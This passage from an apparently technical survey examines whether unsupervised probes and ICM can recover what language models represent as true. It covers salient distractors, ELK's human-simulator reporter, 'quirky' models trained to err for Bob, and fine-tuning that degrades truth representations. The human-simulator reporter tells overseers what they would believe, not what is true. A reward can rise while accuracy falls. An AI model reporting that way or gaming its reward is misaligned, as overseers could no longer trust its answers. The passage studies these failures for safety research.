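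A second set of tests used features that were already in the data. LIAR is a collection of political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, labelled for factual correctness and for political leaning, with no correlation between the two. Civil Comments contains comments from a news site, labelled for features such as toxicity and sexual explicitness. For each dataset, the researchers kept the texts and changed only what the prompt asked about:

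| Dataset | The prompt asks about | What most methods found | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIAR | Political leaning | Political leaning | None |
| LIAR | Factual correctness | Political leaning | Ensembles of PCA probes |
| Civil Comments | Toxicity | Toxicity | None |
| Civil Comments | Sexual explicitness | Toxicity, about as much or more | Bootstrapped few-shot prompting |

This result is more worrying than the Banana experiment because nobody planted a feature, and the prompt clearly specified which feature was wanted. The political statements are also much closer to material that someone might want independently fact-checked.

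However, the LIAR result doesn't show that the model represented truth less prominently than political leaning, because the model may not have represented the truth of many of these statements at all. Many concern details of American politics that a model with 8 billion parameters may not know, and it had to judge them without any reasoning. Either way, the user would get a classifier for political leaning instead of truth.

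The failure also occurs with other methods. A probe trained on labelled comparisons of numbers also followed political leaning. So did bootstrapped few-shot prompting, which uses no probe. In this method, the model labels some examples, then receives them with those labels as worked examples in the next prompt, and the process repeats. These results suggest that part of the problem lies in how the model responds to these texts, and that a better training loss for probes would not fix all of it.

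### Partial resistance

The ensembles that resisted political leaning combine the first 128 or 256 PCA directions instead of using only the first. One version needs no labels. It adds the directions one at a time and reverses any that disagrees with the ensemble so far on more than half of the training examples. If the top direction follows political leaning, the others can outvote it. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), which summarizes the same experiments, reports that these ensembles avoided the distractor on LIAR but not on Civil Comments.

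Canavan and colleagues gave every direction equal variance before combining them on the maths problems with the sycophancy cue, and this made performance worse. This suggests that high-variance directions are not the whole problem. Performance probably fell because most low-variance directions carry little except noise, so giving them equal weight hides truth as well as the distractor.

Cluster normalisation did not appreciably help either, giving CCS and contrast PCA about the same accuracy on the same problems as ordinary normalisation. The difference from the Mistral-7B result may come from the distractor's position. A random word at the very end of a text directly changes the activation at that token, and the texts fall into obvious clusters. The professor's remark comes before two full solutions, and the relevant feature is which solution it agrees with. The pair averages probably vary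 much more with the maths problem than with that agreement, so the clusters would not separate the two cases and normalisation would not remove the difference between them.

Schouten and Bloem suggest correcting for this differently, by judging a direction on its consistency relative to its variance. A direction does well if the sum of the two halves' scores is small compared with the scores themselves. This helps when the competing direction is inconsistent, as it was at the full stop in Llama-2-7b. It doesn't help against the added word, because the two halves' scores along $c$ are $+w_i|c|$ and $-w_i|c|$, which cancel exactly, as the scores along $t$ do. The correction would remove the word's advantage in variance, but the two directions would then be tied.

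### Noticing the problem without labels

In each of these experiments, the researchers knew about the distractor and had labels for it. A user without that knowledge or those labels may not notice that a probe has found the distractor instead. In an example from Canavan and colleagues, unsupervised methods did poorly at detecting malicious computer commands even with balanced training data. The researchers attribute this partly to salient features such as answer length. Safe and malicious sequences have similar lengths, so a probe that tracks length does not help distinguish them.

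Without using labels, a user can train CCS from many random starts and check whether the probes agree. In the Banana experiment they disagreed, which would have warned a user that the pairs contained more than one contrast. Schouten and Bloem found similar instability in Llama-2-7b. Over 30 starts, CCS's accuracy had a standard deviation of less than half a point on simple statements about cities, but 14 points on SNLI, where the task is to decide how one sentence relates to another.

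Agreement is much weaker evidence, because it shows only that one feature dominates. Contrast PCA doesn't depend on a random starting probe, and it reliably found Banana and Shed. A better check is to add a harmless distractor, as Farquhar and colleagues recommend for evaluating new methods, and see whether the probe's answers start to follow it. If they follow even a weak distractor, the feature the probe followed before was not very salient, and an unnoticed feature in the original data could have displaced truth just as easily.

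## Can unlabelled probes tell truth from human belief?

A few labelled examples are enough to detect a probe that follows a random word, because about half its answers will be wrong. It is much harder to detect a probe that follows what people believe, since its answers are correct wherever people are right.

Suppose the people who label a test set are right about 98% of the statements. Judged by their labels, a probe that follows their beliefs exactly scores 100%, while one that follows the truth exactly scores only 98%. In a post accompanying their paper, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues make a related objection to the 2022 results. They see no evidence that CCS recovered the model's own knowledge rather than that of some simulated person, since both might agree with the labels on most of a dataset.

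### Why a model would represent belief

A human-belief feature is a pattern in the activations that tracks what people, or some particular person, would say is true. Language models have a good reason to develop such features, because what people write depends on the facts mostly through what they believe. Let $Y$ be the truth of a claim, $B$ what a writer believes about it, and $T$ the text that the writer produces. If the truth affects the text only through the belief, then

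$$P(T \mid B, Y) = P(T \mid B)$$

and a model that knows the belief gains nothing from also knowing the truth. Relying on the truth can even make its predictions worse. Suppose 70% of writers say that humans use a tenth of their brains and 30% say that they use all of them. The best possible prediction then costs 0.88 bits per text on average, while a model that gives the correct answer a probability of 99% pays 4.66 bits.

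Knowing the truth helps a model predict what people believe. Someone who reports a football score or the result of an experiment is usually right, so a model that can work out the result can predict the report. Training on text therefore rewards a model for representing both truth and belief, but the reward for representing truth is smallest on subjects where people are wrong and never find out.

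The classical conditions don't help separate truth from human belief, because a coherent believer's opinions can meet them as well as truth can. The earlier example with three views showed this for independence. If belief meets the conditions, the theorems guarantee that a learner can find belief.

### Reporting what the model knows

The distinction between truth and human belief is older than CCS. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor takes camera footage and a planned sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. A thief might swap the diamond for a fake, or tamper with the camera so that the diamond still appears to be there. The footage would look fine in either case, but the predictor must account for what the thief did to predict it correctly.

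To get at this hidden information, the developers add a second part, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal computations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train it on scenarios simple enough for people to be sure of the answers. Two quite different reporters would do equally well in this training:

- The **direct translator** converts the predictor's picture of the situation into human terms. Its answers are what a person *should* believe.
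- The **human simulator** works out what a person would conclude from the footage and the actions. Its answers are what a person *would* believe.

The direct translator and the human simulator disagree only when people can't tell what happened. If the thief tampers with the camera undetectably, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone and the human simulator answers that it is safe. Training gives no reason to prefer the direct translator. If the labels contain even a few human mistakes, the human simulator fits them better.

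Christiano and colleagues also consider checking whether a reporter's answers are consistent across situations. For example, two break-ins might be nearly identical, but with tampering visible in only one. A human simulator would report tampering only in that one, which looks suspicious. But a reporter could learn to give whatever answers pass the checks. Christiano and colleagues suspect that some such strategy always exists, because otherwise the checks alone would determine the truth. They call this argument far from watertight.

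Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a formal version of part of this worry in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. Their example is an AI that answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. The reports don't include sunshine, so the developers can reward answers about sunshine only for matching what they would conclude, not for being true. An AI that predicts their conclusions therefore earns the highest possible reward, even when conditions change. The theorem states that if training depends only on an AI's behaviour, no system of feedback can guarantee an honest AI, even if all the feedback during training is correct.

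The theorem rules out certainty but leaves open how often training would produce an honest AI in practice. It also doesn't cover methods that use a model's internals, so probes might have an advantage. A linear probe is too simple to work out what a person would conclude, so it can act as a human simulator only if the model has already computed that conclusion and represents it along some direction. Researchers can test whether models do this and whether unlabelled methods then pick that direction.

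### Alice's opinion of a film

Farquhar and colleagues tested whether unlabelled probes would follow the opinions of a fictional character. Their first experiment used film reviews and Chinchilla-70B. Each prompt said that Alice is an expert on the sentiment of reviews, and that everyone agrees with her and always copies her answers. Either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", chosen at random, followed the review. The two halves of the contrast pair then ended with "I think it is positive" and "I think it is negative".

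CCS, contrast PCA and k-means all predicted Alice's opinion accurately but failed to predict the sentiment of the review. Unlike in the Banana experiment, the CCS probes did not split into two groups depending on their random starting weights. In a plot of the activations, the main clusters matched Alice's opinion, and each contained smaller clusters that matched the review's sentiment. For a version of T5-11B fine-tuned to follow instructions, the result was similarly clear only when Alice emphasized her opinion by repeating it in several different sentences.

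Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe may only detect whether the two sentiment words in the prompt, Alice's and the final one, are the same. This is a simpler explanation than that the probe found Alice's beliefs. "Alice would agree with this answer" and "the two words match" are both true for the "positive" half when Alice calls the review positive, and for the "negative" half when she calls it negative. The two properties have the same value in every text, so no measurement on these prompts can separate them. One could separate them by having Alice express her opinion without either word, for example by saying that she would happily watch the film again.

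A third possibility is that the probe follows the model's prediction of the next word. If everyone always copies Alice, the narrator who goes on to write "I think it is" will presumably copy her too, so such a probe would give the same answers as one that followed Alice's opinion. As with the professor's hint in the maths problems, it is hard to tell whether the probe picked up a distracting feature or the prompt changed the model's prediction.

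Laurito and colleagues repeated the experiment and found a weaker effect. With Alice's opinion in the prompt, CCS probes on Mistral-7B averaged 56% accuracy on the reviews. Only a few of them followed Alice, so most seem to have tracked neither the correct answer nor her opinion. Contrast PCA still reached 68%. Alice's opinion often distracted the probes in other models, though less than in the original experiment. Cluster normalisation raised the accuracy of CCS on Mistral-7B to 77%, but left contrast PCA almost unchanged at 69%.

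### Alice's dislike of companies

The second experiment avoided the matching words. The task was to choose the topic of a short text from two options, and the prompt began with worked examples answered by Alice. She answered correctly except when the topic was a company, and the prompt explained that she always gives the wrong answer in those cases because she doesn't like capitalism. The prompt didn't give Alice's opinion on the final text, so a probe could track her opinion only if the model had inferred it.

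Alice was wrong only about companies, and half of the texts were about companies, so her answers were right exactly half the time. The researchers fixed the sign of each probe using only the texts about other topics. A probe that followed the truth would then be right about everything, and one that followed Alice would be wrong only about companies.

Almost half of the 50 CCS probes followed Alice's opinion. They did well on the other topics, so the method hadn't failed in general. Contrast PCA and k-means mostly gave the correct answers for companies too. But the activations formed four clusters, one for each combination of topic choice and Alice's opinion, so a method could have split them by either one.

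This is better evidence than the first experiment, but it also has a simpler explanation. Language models tend to continue the pattern of worked examples, so Chinchilla may have been about to give the wrong answer for companies. The probes may have detected that upcoming answer, so we can't tell whether the model represented Alice as a person with opinions.

Laurito and colleagues repeated the experiment on three other models and failed to replicate the result. CCS had high accuracy in all three, with or without cluster normalisation. The open models in their study are mostly about a tenth the size of Chinchilla, so perhaps they don't represent Alice's answers strongly enough for a probe to learn them instead of the correct answers. Or perhaps the original effect depends on details of one model.

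In a third attempt, Farquhar and colleagues built a set of statements that implied a political stance associated with mistaken beliefs. They looked for CCS probes that classified statements according to those beliefs, but mostly found inconsistent probes with low accuracy. They list a bug, a model too weak to detect the pattern, and poor generalisation from the training data as possible reasons. All but one of them still put the chance that CCS can discover other people's beliefs at about 90–95%, and the other put it at 75%. These estimates are high given the evidence and seem to rest mostly on theoretical arguments.

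### Models that make mistakes for Bob

Alice exists only in a prompt, whereas Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained wrong answers into the models themselves. They fine-tuned eight models on each of 12 datasets, which gave 96 "quirky" models. Like the models in EleutherAI's experiments, these make systematic mistakes when the prompt mentions Bob but not when it mentions Alice. For sums, Bob accepts a result if it equals the correct one with the first digit increased by one. He judges reviews by whether they contain any word from a list of 2,000 positive words.

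The main test imitates a situation in which people can check only easy questions. The researchers trained probes on the easiest quarter of the questions, with Alice in the prompt, and tested them on the hardest quarter, with Bob in the prompt. They measured the share of the performance gap that each probe recovered:

$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{AUROC} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

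The floor of 0.53 comes from a probe trained to predict Bob's answers, and the ceiling of 0.87 from one trained on correct labels in Alice's contexts. A share of 0 is therefore no better than listening to Bob, and a share of 1 is as good as listening to Alice. These are the averages over models and datasets, with the AUROC worked out from the share:

| Method | Training data | Share of the gap | AUROC |
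|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised probe on contrast pairs | Alice's easy questions, with labels | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| CCS | Alice's easy questions | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Contrast PCA | Alice's easy questions | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Contrast PCA | All questions, Alice's and Bob's | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| CCS | All questions, Alice's and Bob's | 0.15 | 0.58 |

The first three rows show that the models still represent the truth when they are about to give Bob's answer, and that even probes trained without labels can recover part of it. A supervised probe trained directly in Bob's contexts came very close to the ceiling, so almost all the information is there. In middle layers, supervised probes trained on Alice's answers mostly kept tracking the truth when Bob's name appeared. In later layers, they sometimes followed the model's output instead.

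The last two rows are the relevant ones for unlabelled methods. CCS needs no labels, so it should be able to train on everything, including the hard questions and the contexts where the model can't be trusted. But when it was trained on everything, it lost almost three-quarters of its advantage over the floor, even though the researchers used correct labels to fix the probe's sign.

The better result for CCS depended on someone choosing the right training data. In Alice's contexts, the model's output agrees with the truth, so a probe that follows either one will be right. Selecting those contexts removes the main conflict between truth and what a probe might learn instead before training begins. This is a form of supervision, because someone has to know that the model answers honestly there. Mallen and colleagues conclude that CCS and contrast PCA don't benefit directly from being unsupervised.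 They value these methods because a probe that works on its training data usually keeps tracking the truth in Bob's contexts.

The fall doesn't show that the probes switched to Bob's beliefs. Training on all questions adds both Bob and hard questions, and none of the five main experiments separates the two causes. The probes may also have found something unrelated to either character. The fall varied a lot between datasets. The share for CCS dropped from 0.93 to 0.28 on reviews but barely changed on squaring numbers.

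The wording of the prompt matters here too. When varied prompts for Mistral 7B all ended with the question "Is the statement factually correct?", contrast PCA trained on all questions recovered 0.67 of the gap. This was slightly more than when it was trained on Alice's easy questions (0.64) and about as much as the supervised probe on contrast pairs (0.65). When the prompts varied without this ending, the share was −0.05. Asking about factual correctness may have made truth the most salient difference between the two halves of each contrast pair, but the common ending may also have helped by making the prompts more alike.

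Bob's answers are also easier to tell apart from the truth than human beliefs are. The models had learned most of the relevant facts before light fine-tuning taught them Bob's mistakes, and a single name distinguishes his answers from the correct ones. A popular misconception would have been in the training text from the start, written by many people and without a name to mark it.

### How many truth-like features are there?

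Even if unlabelled methods can't choose between truth and belief, they might produce a short list of candidates. Collin Burns, the first author of the 2022 CCS paper, has argued for this approach. Burns suspects that the models of 2022 may have represented only roughly what a person would say is true, but that stronger models will also represent what they themselves take to be true. Keeping track of both would be useful to a model, but keeping track of what one particular celebrity would think about every sentence it reads would hardly be. Burns therefore expects only a few truth-like features, probably between two and eight. One could search for them one at a time, then pick the right one using only one to three bits of information.

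Burns also suggests a way to get those bits without labels. On questions that no human can answer, a feature for human belief should have low confidence, while a feature for the model's own knowledge should have high confidence. This might work if people knew what they didn't know, but they hold many misconceptions with complete confidence. The method also needs probes whose confidence is informative, but the probes that Canavan and colleagues tested were about as confident about political opinions as about arithmetic.

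Farquhar and colleagues expect many more candidates. Representing superstitions and the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people helps a model predict internet text. Models can also represent more features than they have dimensions by letting features overlap. Some of these features may appear only under certain prompts, so a search could miss the model's own knowledge.

The simulated believers need not be human. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that a very capable AI might represent an agent almost identical to itself but wrong about the point in question, because imagining that one is wrong is a useful way to reason. Human ignorance would not help to identify such a feature. The researchers are 70% confident that unsupervised methods based on consistency won't directly help to make AI safe, and more than 95% confident that CCS won't.

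The number of candidates matters less than whether they disagree on questions people can check. Choosing one out of 1,024 takes only ten bits, and Burns accepts that a list of this length would still be manageable. But those bits have to come from questions on which the candidates disagree. If two features give the same answer to every question people can check, checking cannot separate them, even if they are the only two on the list.

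### What models represent about other people's beliefs

Models can represent truth and somebody's belief at the same time. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) used short stories in which a character either sees or misses a change. In one story, Noor fills a jug with oat milk and a colleague swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version but not in the other. The researchers trained supervised linear probes on Mistral-7B to predict whether a statement about the milk was true and whether Noor believed it.

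They trained a separate probe on each attention head, a component that moves information between tokens. Probes on many heads could detect what was true in the story. Probes for the character's belief did no better than guessing on most heads, but reached over 80% accuracy on a group of heads in the middle layers. These representations also affected the model's answers. When a character held a false belief, Mistral-7B identified that belief correctly only 33% of the time. Pushing the activations along a direction for "the character believes this, but it is false" raised this to 66%, while pushing them along a random direction had no effect.

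*From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) reports similar heads in LLaVA-Next-Video, a model that takes video as input. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports evidence that belief representations become more reliable with model size and instruction tuning. This somewhat supports Burns's prediction that stronger models will keep the perspectives separate, but it also means that the features competing with truth become more reliable.

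Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, studied how a model keeps belief and reality apart. They gave models texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red", then asked about either Anna's belief or the cup. By copying small parts of the activations from one text to another, they found that one part stores a colour and works in much the same way whether the colour is believed or real. Another part, at the end of the question, selects whether the model reports the believed or the real colour.

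The selectors for belief and reality are separate and nearly perpendicular. In OLMo-2, removing the belief selector lowered accuracy on questions about Anna from 96% to 0%, and removing the reality selector lowered accuracy on questions about the cup from 100% to 2%. When a question mentioned neither Anna nor reality, the models gave the real colour 75% to 100% of the time.

Farquhar and colleagues write that they would become more optimistic if someone showed that a model encodes its own knowledge differently from simulated knowledge. The selectors are a step toward showing this, but in these texts "reality" is just another sentence in the prompt, so the experiment doesn't test what the model knows about the world.

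The selectors also suggest that both sides may be partly right. A model may make only a few perspectives available at a time, as Burns expects, while the prompt determines which ones, as Farquhar and colleagues expect. In a preliminary test on one model, Steele and colleagues found another selector, for what one character thinks another character believes. If models generally work this way, a list of the truth-like features found under one prompt would be a poor guide to how many there are under others.

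### Does role-play change what a model represents as true?

If playing a character changed a model's truth direction, there would be little hope of separating truth from belief even with labels. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested this in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* by having Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B play historical figures such as Darwin. They compared false statements the character would have accepted, such as that an invisible ether carries light waves, with false statements on the same topics that the character would have rejected.

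The truth probes were supervised, with their scores scaled so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones 1. Fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on 300 in-character answers made it adopt the role almost completely, but raised the score of the character's false beliefs by only 0.05. When challenged, the model defended those beliefs 14% of the time. A separate probe for what the character would accept had a cosine similarity of −0.003 with the truth probe, so the two directions were nearly unrelated.

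This helps supervised probes. But because truth and the character's beliefs are both clean directions, an unlabelled method might find either one.

Other kinds of training did change the truth representation. The researchers fine-tuned some models on harmful material such as bad medical advice, which can also make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. In the Llama version, statements that denied historical atrocities or endorsed the people behind them moved 0.28 closer to "true", and the model defended its false claims 56% of the time. A more thorough method of training a character had a smaller effect, about 0.12. In such cases, even a perfect readout of what the model represents as true would contain errors.

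The beliefs of historical figures are also easier to separate from the truth than present-day opinion is. Most modern texts treat the ether as a mistake, so a model has plenty of evidence that Darwin's contemporaries were wrong about it. When most people still hold a misconception, most of the textual evidence supports it. To test whether unlabelled probes can do better than popular opinion, researchers would need questions with known answers that the model gets right internally and most people get wrong.

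## Does coherence across many answers do better?

CCS never compares one question with another, so answers chosen by coin toss can satisfy it perfectly. Internal coherence maximisation (ICM) does compare answers across questions. Wen, Ankner and colleagues introduced it in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* as a method of unsupervised elicitation, which means getting correct answers from a model without any labels for the task. ICM labels a whole dataset with the model's own predictions, without using activations or training a probe. It looks for labels that don't contradict each other and that the model can predict from one another.

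### The objective

Each example $x_i$ is a text such as a question and a proposed answer, followed by "I think this claim is". Its label $y_i$ is "True" or "False". To see how well one label fits the rest, ICM shows the model all the other examples with their labels and reads off the probability of this one. The sum of the logarithms is the mutual predictability of the dataset $D$:

$$\mathcal P(D) = \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i,\; D \setminus (x_i, y_i))$$

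Coin-toss labels score low because no model can predict them better than chance. With 600 questions, the sum averages at most $600 \ln 0.5 = -416$. Labels that follow a concept the model can infer with 90% confidence score $600 \ln 0.9 = -63$.

Giving every example the same label is also very predictable. ICM therefore subtracts the number of contradictions $\mathcal I(D)$, found with simple rules such as "two different answers to a maths problem can't both be true":

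$$U(D) = \alpha\,\mathcal P(D) - \mathcal I(D)$$

The weight $\alpha$ usually starts at 50. Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Claims 1 and 2 need opposite labels, and so do claims 3 and 4. Here are the scores for some invented probabilities, with every label in a row equally predictable:

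| Labels for claims 1 to 4 | Probability of each label | $\mathcal P$ | $\mathcal I$ | $U$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, True, False, True | 0.90 | −0.42 | 0 | −21 |
| True, False, True, False | 0.70 | −1.43 | 0 | −71 |
| False, True, True, False | 0.30 | −4.82 | 0 | −241 |
| True, True, True, True | 0.95 | −0.21 | 4 | −14 |

ICM scores the correct labels higher than their exact reverse because the model has already learned something about what "True" means. CCS, by contrast, gives both sets of labels the same score.

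The last row has the best score even though it contains contradictions. Each contradictory pair lowers the score by only two points (the formula counts it in both orders), and raising one label's probability from 0.90 to 0.94 is enough to offset that. Wen and colleagues found that maximising $U$ alone left many contradictions, so their search removes them directly.

### The search

With $n$ examples there are $2^n$ possible labellings, far too many to try. ICM searches step by step:

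1. Label eight random examples at random and fix any contradictions.
2. Pick an example, which may already have a label. Unlabelled examples with a logical link to labelled ones get about 100 times the usual weight.
3. Give it the label the model finds more likely, given all the current labels.
4. If this contradicts another label, try the consistent combinations for the two and keep the one with the best score.
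5. Keep the change if $U$ rises. If $U$ falls by $d$, keep it with probability $e^{-d/T}$.
6. Go back to step 2.

The temperature $T$ starts at 10 and falls to about 1.3 after 1,000 steps. At that point the search accepts a drop of one point 46% of the time and a drop of ten points almost never. Accepting some drops helps it escape labellings that no single change can improve.

A new label adds its own log probability, which is never positive, to the score $U$. It can therefore raise $U$ only by making the existing labels easier to predict or by removing contradictions. This favours easy examples, whose labels have log probabilities close to zero. The search can recover from early mistakes by revising them. Starting from entirely wrong labels lowered accuracy only moderately on TruthfulQA with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

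The finished labels then serve as worked examples in a prompt or as training data for fine-tuning.

### Results on truth, arithmetic and helpfulness

Wen and colleagues used about 2,000 to 2,600 training examples per task. The model had to judge answers to TruthfulQA questions, check solutions to grade-school maths problems, or decide which of two responses was more helpful and harmless. These are the accuracies in percent, with Llama 3.1 8B for maths and the 70B model for the other two:

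| Source of labels | TruthfulQA | Maths | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark or human labels | 92.0 | 78.1 | 65.5 |
| ICM | 90.9 | 77.0 | 68.0 |
| GPT-4o | 81.9 | 75.1 | 65.2 |
| No labels, CCS probe | 63.0 | 67.0 | 53.0 |

For helpfulness, the first row uses one annotator's judgement per example, while the test labels are majority votes of four people. This may be why ICM beat the human labels there.

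The CCS figures use the best layer and the better of the two signs, which favors CCS. But CCS fits a linear probe to a fixed model, while the other rows come from fine-tuning the model, so the comparison doesn't show that ICM's objective is better.

In one task, five annotators saw pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and identified the man's post only 60% of the time. ICM reached 79.7%, close to the 80.5% achieved with correct labels. So the method can do much better than human labellers, at least when the model hasn't read the same mistakes many times.

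Wen and colleagues also used a variant of ICM to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. The assistant did about as well on average as a version trained with human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on maths and code.

The TruthfulQA result is the most relevant to truth, but it is flawed because the consistency rule for this dataset uses the correct labels, as Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*. Two answers to the same question must get the same label if their correct labels match. For example, one question asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host a national government, and the answers include London, Rome and Moscow. The rule requires the search to label these three either all true or all false. They contradict each other, so they can't all be true, which makes "all false" an easy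 guess.

This leak probably explains only part of the result, because removing the consistency rule made ICM only moderately worse on TruthfulQA. On helpfulness, ICM without the rule almost always gave every example the same label.

### A concept the model can't guess

Wen and colleagues also built a task on which ICM should fail. They preferred every poem that mentioned the sun, but told the model only to judge which of two poems was better. ICM did no better than guessing.

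This confirms that ICM can't find a concept that isn't salient to the model, but that limit is easy to accept, since nothing in the task pointed to the sun. Canavan and colleagues found a more worrying failure, in which the prompt clearly asked for truth but the labels followed something else. They used bootstrapped prompting instead of ICM because it produces labels of similar accuracy with much less compute.

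ICM can also go wrong on ordinary tasks. When Shrivastava and colleagues ran the published code on the helpfulness data, the accuracy of the labels rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples. Without correct labels to measure accuracy, nobody would know when to stop the search. The researchers confirmed their settings with the original team, and report that others had similar trouble.

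### How much of ICM is necessary?

Shrivastava and colleagues tested simpler methods that use only parts of ICM. They measured the share of the possible improvement that each one recovers:

$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{method} - \text{zero-shot}}{\text{correct labels} - \text{zero-shot}}$$

Worked examples with random labels already recovered 53% to 93% of the gap between zero-shot prompting and many-shot prompting with correct labels. These examples contain no information about which answers are right and mostly show the model what the task is and how to respond, so a large part of the gap has little to do with knowledge. A stray space at the end of the original prompts may also have widened the gap, because Llama models usually predict a number after such a space.

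The best simple method combines bootstrapped prompting with consistency. After each round, a program removes contradictions by keeping the most confident answer to each question, and the corrected labels become the worked examples for the next round. The method recovered 83% to 100% of the gap in prompting and 91% to 99% in fine-tuning. It doesn't optimise mutual predictability directly, but labels predicted from other labels tend to be mutually predictable.

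Bootstrapping is also much faster. It labelled 1,000 examples in about 40 minutes, while ICM took hours to label 256 with Llama 3.1 70B on four H200 processors.

These results did not hold with about 30,000 training examples instead of about 2,000. Correct labels then gave roughly ten more percentage points of accuracy, while most of the label-free methods didn't improve at all and some fell to 50–55%, close to guessing. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that a large training set teaches the model something new, whereas a small one only brings out what it can already do. They did not test ICM itself at this size. If they are right, matching correct labels on a small dataset is weak evidence that a method can replace them on a large one.

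### What self-training theory guarantees

Bootstrapping is a kind of self-training, in which a model learns from labels that it or an earlier model produced. This can help even though the new model learns from the old one's mistakes.

Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, prove that it can if the new model must also give the same answer to neighbouring examples. Neighbours are examples that small changes can make alike, such as two slightly different crops of one photo. The theorem has three conditions:

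- The old labels are wrong on less than a third of every class.
- Any set of examples no larger than this has neighbours in its own class that make up at least $c$ times as large a share, with $c > 3$. This is a form of expansion.
- Only a small share $\mu$ of examples lie so close to another class that a small change alters the correct answer.

The new error is then at most

$$\frac{2}{c-1}\,\text{old error} + \frac{2c}{c-1}\,\mu$$

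where $c$ can't exceed one divided by the worst error rate in any class. Suppose the old labels are wrong on 10% of each class, $c = 9$ and $\mu = 0.4\%$. The new error is at most $2.5\% + 0.9\% = 3.4\%$. As in the theorem of Lang and colleagues, correctly labelled neighbours correct the mistakes.

A second theorem needs no old labels. The learner looks for the most consistent classifier that still uses every class often enough. If every set of up to half a class expands by a factor of 1.5, the classifier's error is at most $3\mu$, but only up to renaming the classes, so the sign ambiguity remains.

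Unlike the cluster theorems of Rigollet and of Singh and colleagues, this result doesn't require the amount of data to grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, as long as a neural network can separate the classes by a wide margin. Wei and colleagues checked expansion on artificial photographs made by a generator network, which could supply as many neighbours as they wanted.

The theorem doesn't cover ICM or bootstrapping, because neither requires consistency between neighbours in this sense. Adding paraphrases as neighbours wouldn't fix misconceptions, because rewordings of a false claim share its wrong label.

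Correct answers to other questions might still help, since a single network answers them all. Some evidence for this comes from reinforcement learning that rewards a model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. According to *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026), this method assumes that agreement goes with correctness. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), the majority answer to some held-out problems was wrong before training. After training, the majority answer to these problems became correct about three times as often as fresh sampling alone would produce. Training with correct labels still gave better final results.

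Longer training can undo the gains. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that, of the models tested, only a maths-specialised model stayed stable when trained with majority voting. For a small Llama model, the reward kept rising while accuracy on maths problems fell, so the decline could not be detected from the reward alone.

### Which classical condition does mutual predictability replace?

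Of the classical conditions, mutual predictability is closest to low-density separation. If we used it to train a linear probe, a classifier trained on all the other examples would have to place each example far from its boundary to predict that example's label confidently. If this holds for every example, the boundary runs through an empty region.

Shrivastava and colleagues tried a probe of this kind, and it did about as well as CCS. They attribute this to both methods searching for a wide margin, which CCS does through its confidence loss. So ICM's large lead over CCS may come mostly from using the whole model instead of a linear probe.

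For the whole model, the gap that matters is between concepts rather than between points in activation space. ICM finds the labelling whose rule the model can most easily learn from worked examples. Salience is therefore a problem again, because the easiest rule may be "the answer sounds cautious" or "most people would agree". The contradiction rules serve the same purpose as contrast pairs, and the word "True" provides the anchor. The method has no independent views, because every prediction comes from the same model.

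### Coherence as a short description

In an account from January 2026, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, relate ICM, bootstrapping and debate between models to a single objective. They define the coherence of answers $a_1, \ldots, a_n$ as

$$\chi = \log_2 P(a_1) + \log_2 P(a_2 \mid a_1) + \cdots + \log_2 P(a_n \mid a_1, \ldots, a_{n-1})$$

The score $\chi$ is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the whole set of answers. A compression program based on the model could store the set in about $-\chi$ bits, so the most coherent set of answers has the shortest description.

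In their example, a model expects 30% of people to put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. The other 70% choose at random between two other sauces for burgers, and between two others for fries. For either food alone, each of the other two sauces is likelier than mayonnaise (35% against 30%). But mayonnaise on both has a probability of 30%, while any other combination has at most 17.5%, so choosing the most coherent pair of answers gives mayonnaise for both.

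ICM's objective is slightly different, because it predicts each answer from all the others instead of only the earlier ones. The difference matters when few people hold a view but their answers strongly predict one another. If only 1% of people use mayonnaise on both, that combination has the lowest coherence, at −6.6 bits against −2.0 for each of the others. It still has the highest mutual predictability, because either mayonnaise answer predicts the other with certainty. It scores 0, while the other combinations each score −2.

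Coherence also loses this protection as the number of questions grows. Suppose a model treats its text as coming from one of several kinds of writer. If a kind has probability $w$ and the model can predict each of its answers with probability $p$, then $n$ of its answers have a coherence of roughly

$$\log_2 w + n \log_2 p$$

Suppose a careful writer has $w = 0.5$ and $p = 0.90$, and an ideologue has $w = 0.001$ and $p = 0.95$. The careful writer starts 9 bits ahead but loses 0.078 bits per question, so after about 115 questions the ideologue's answers are more coherent. Qiu and colleagues likewise warn that using too many unlabelled questions can do unlimited damage to accuracy.

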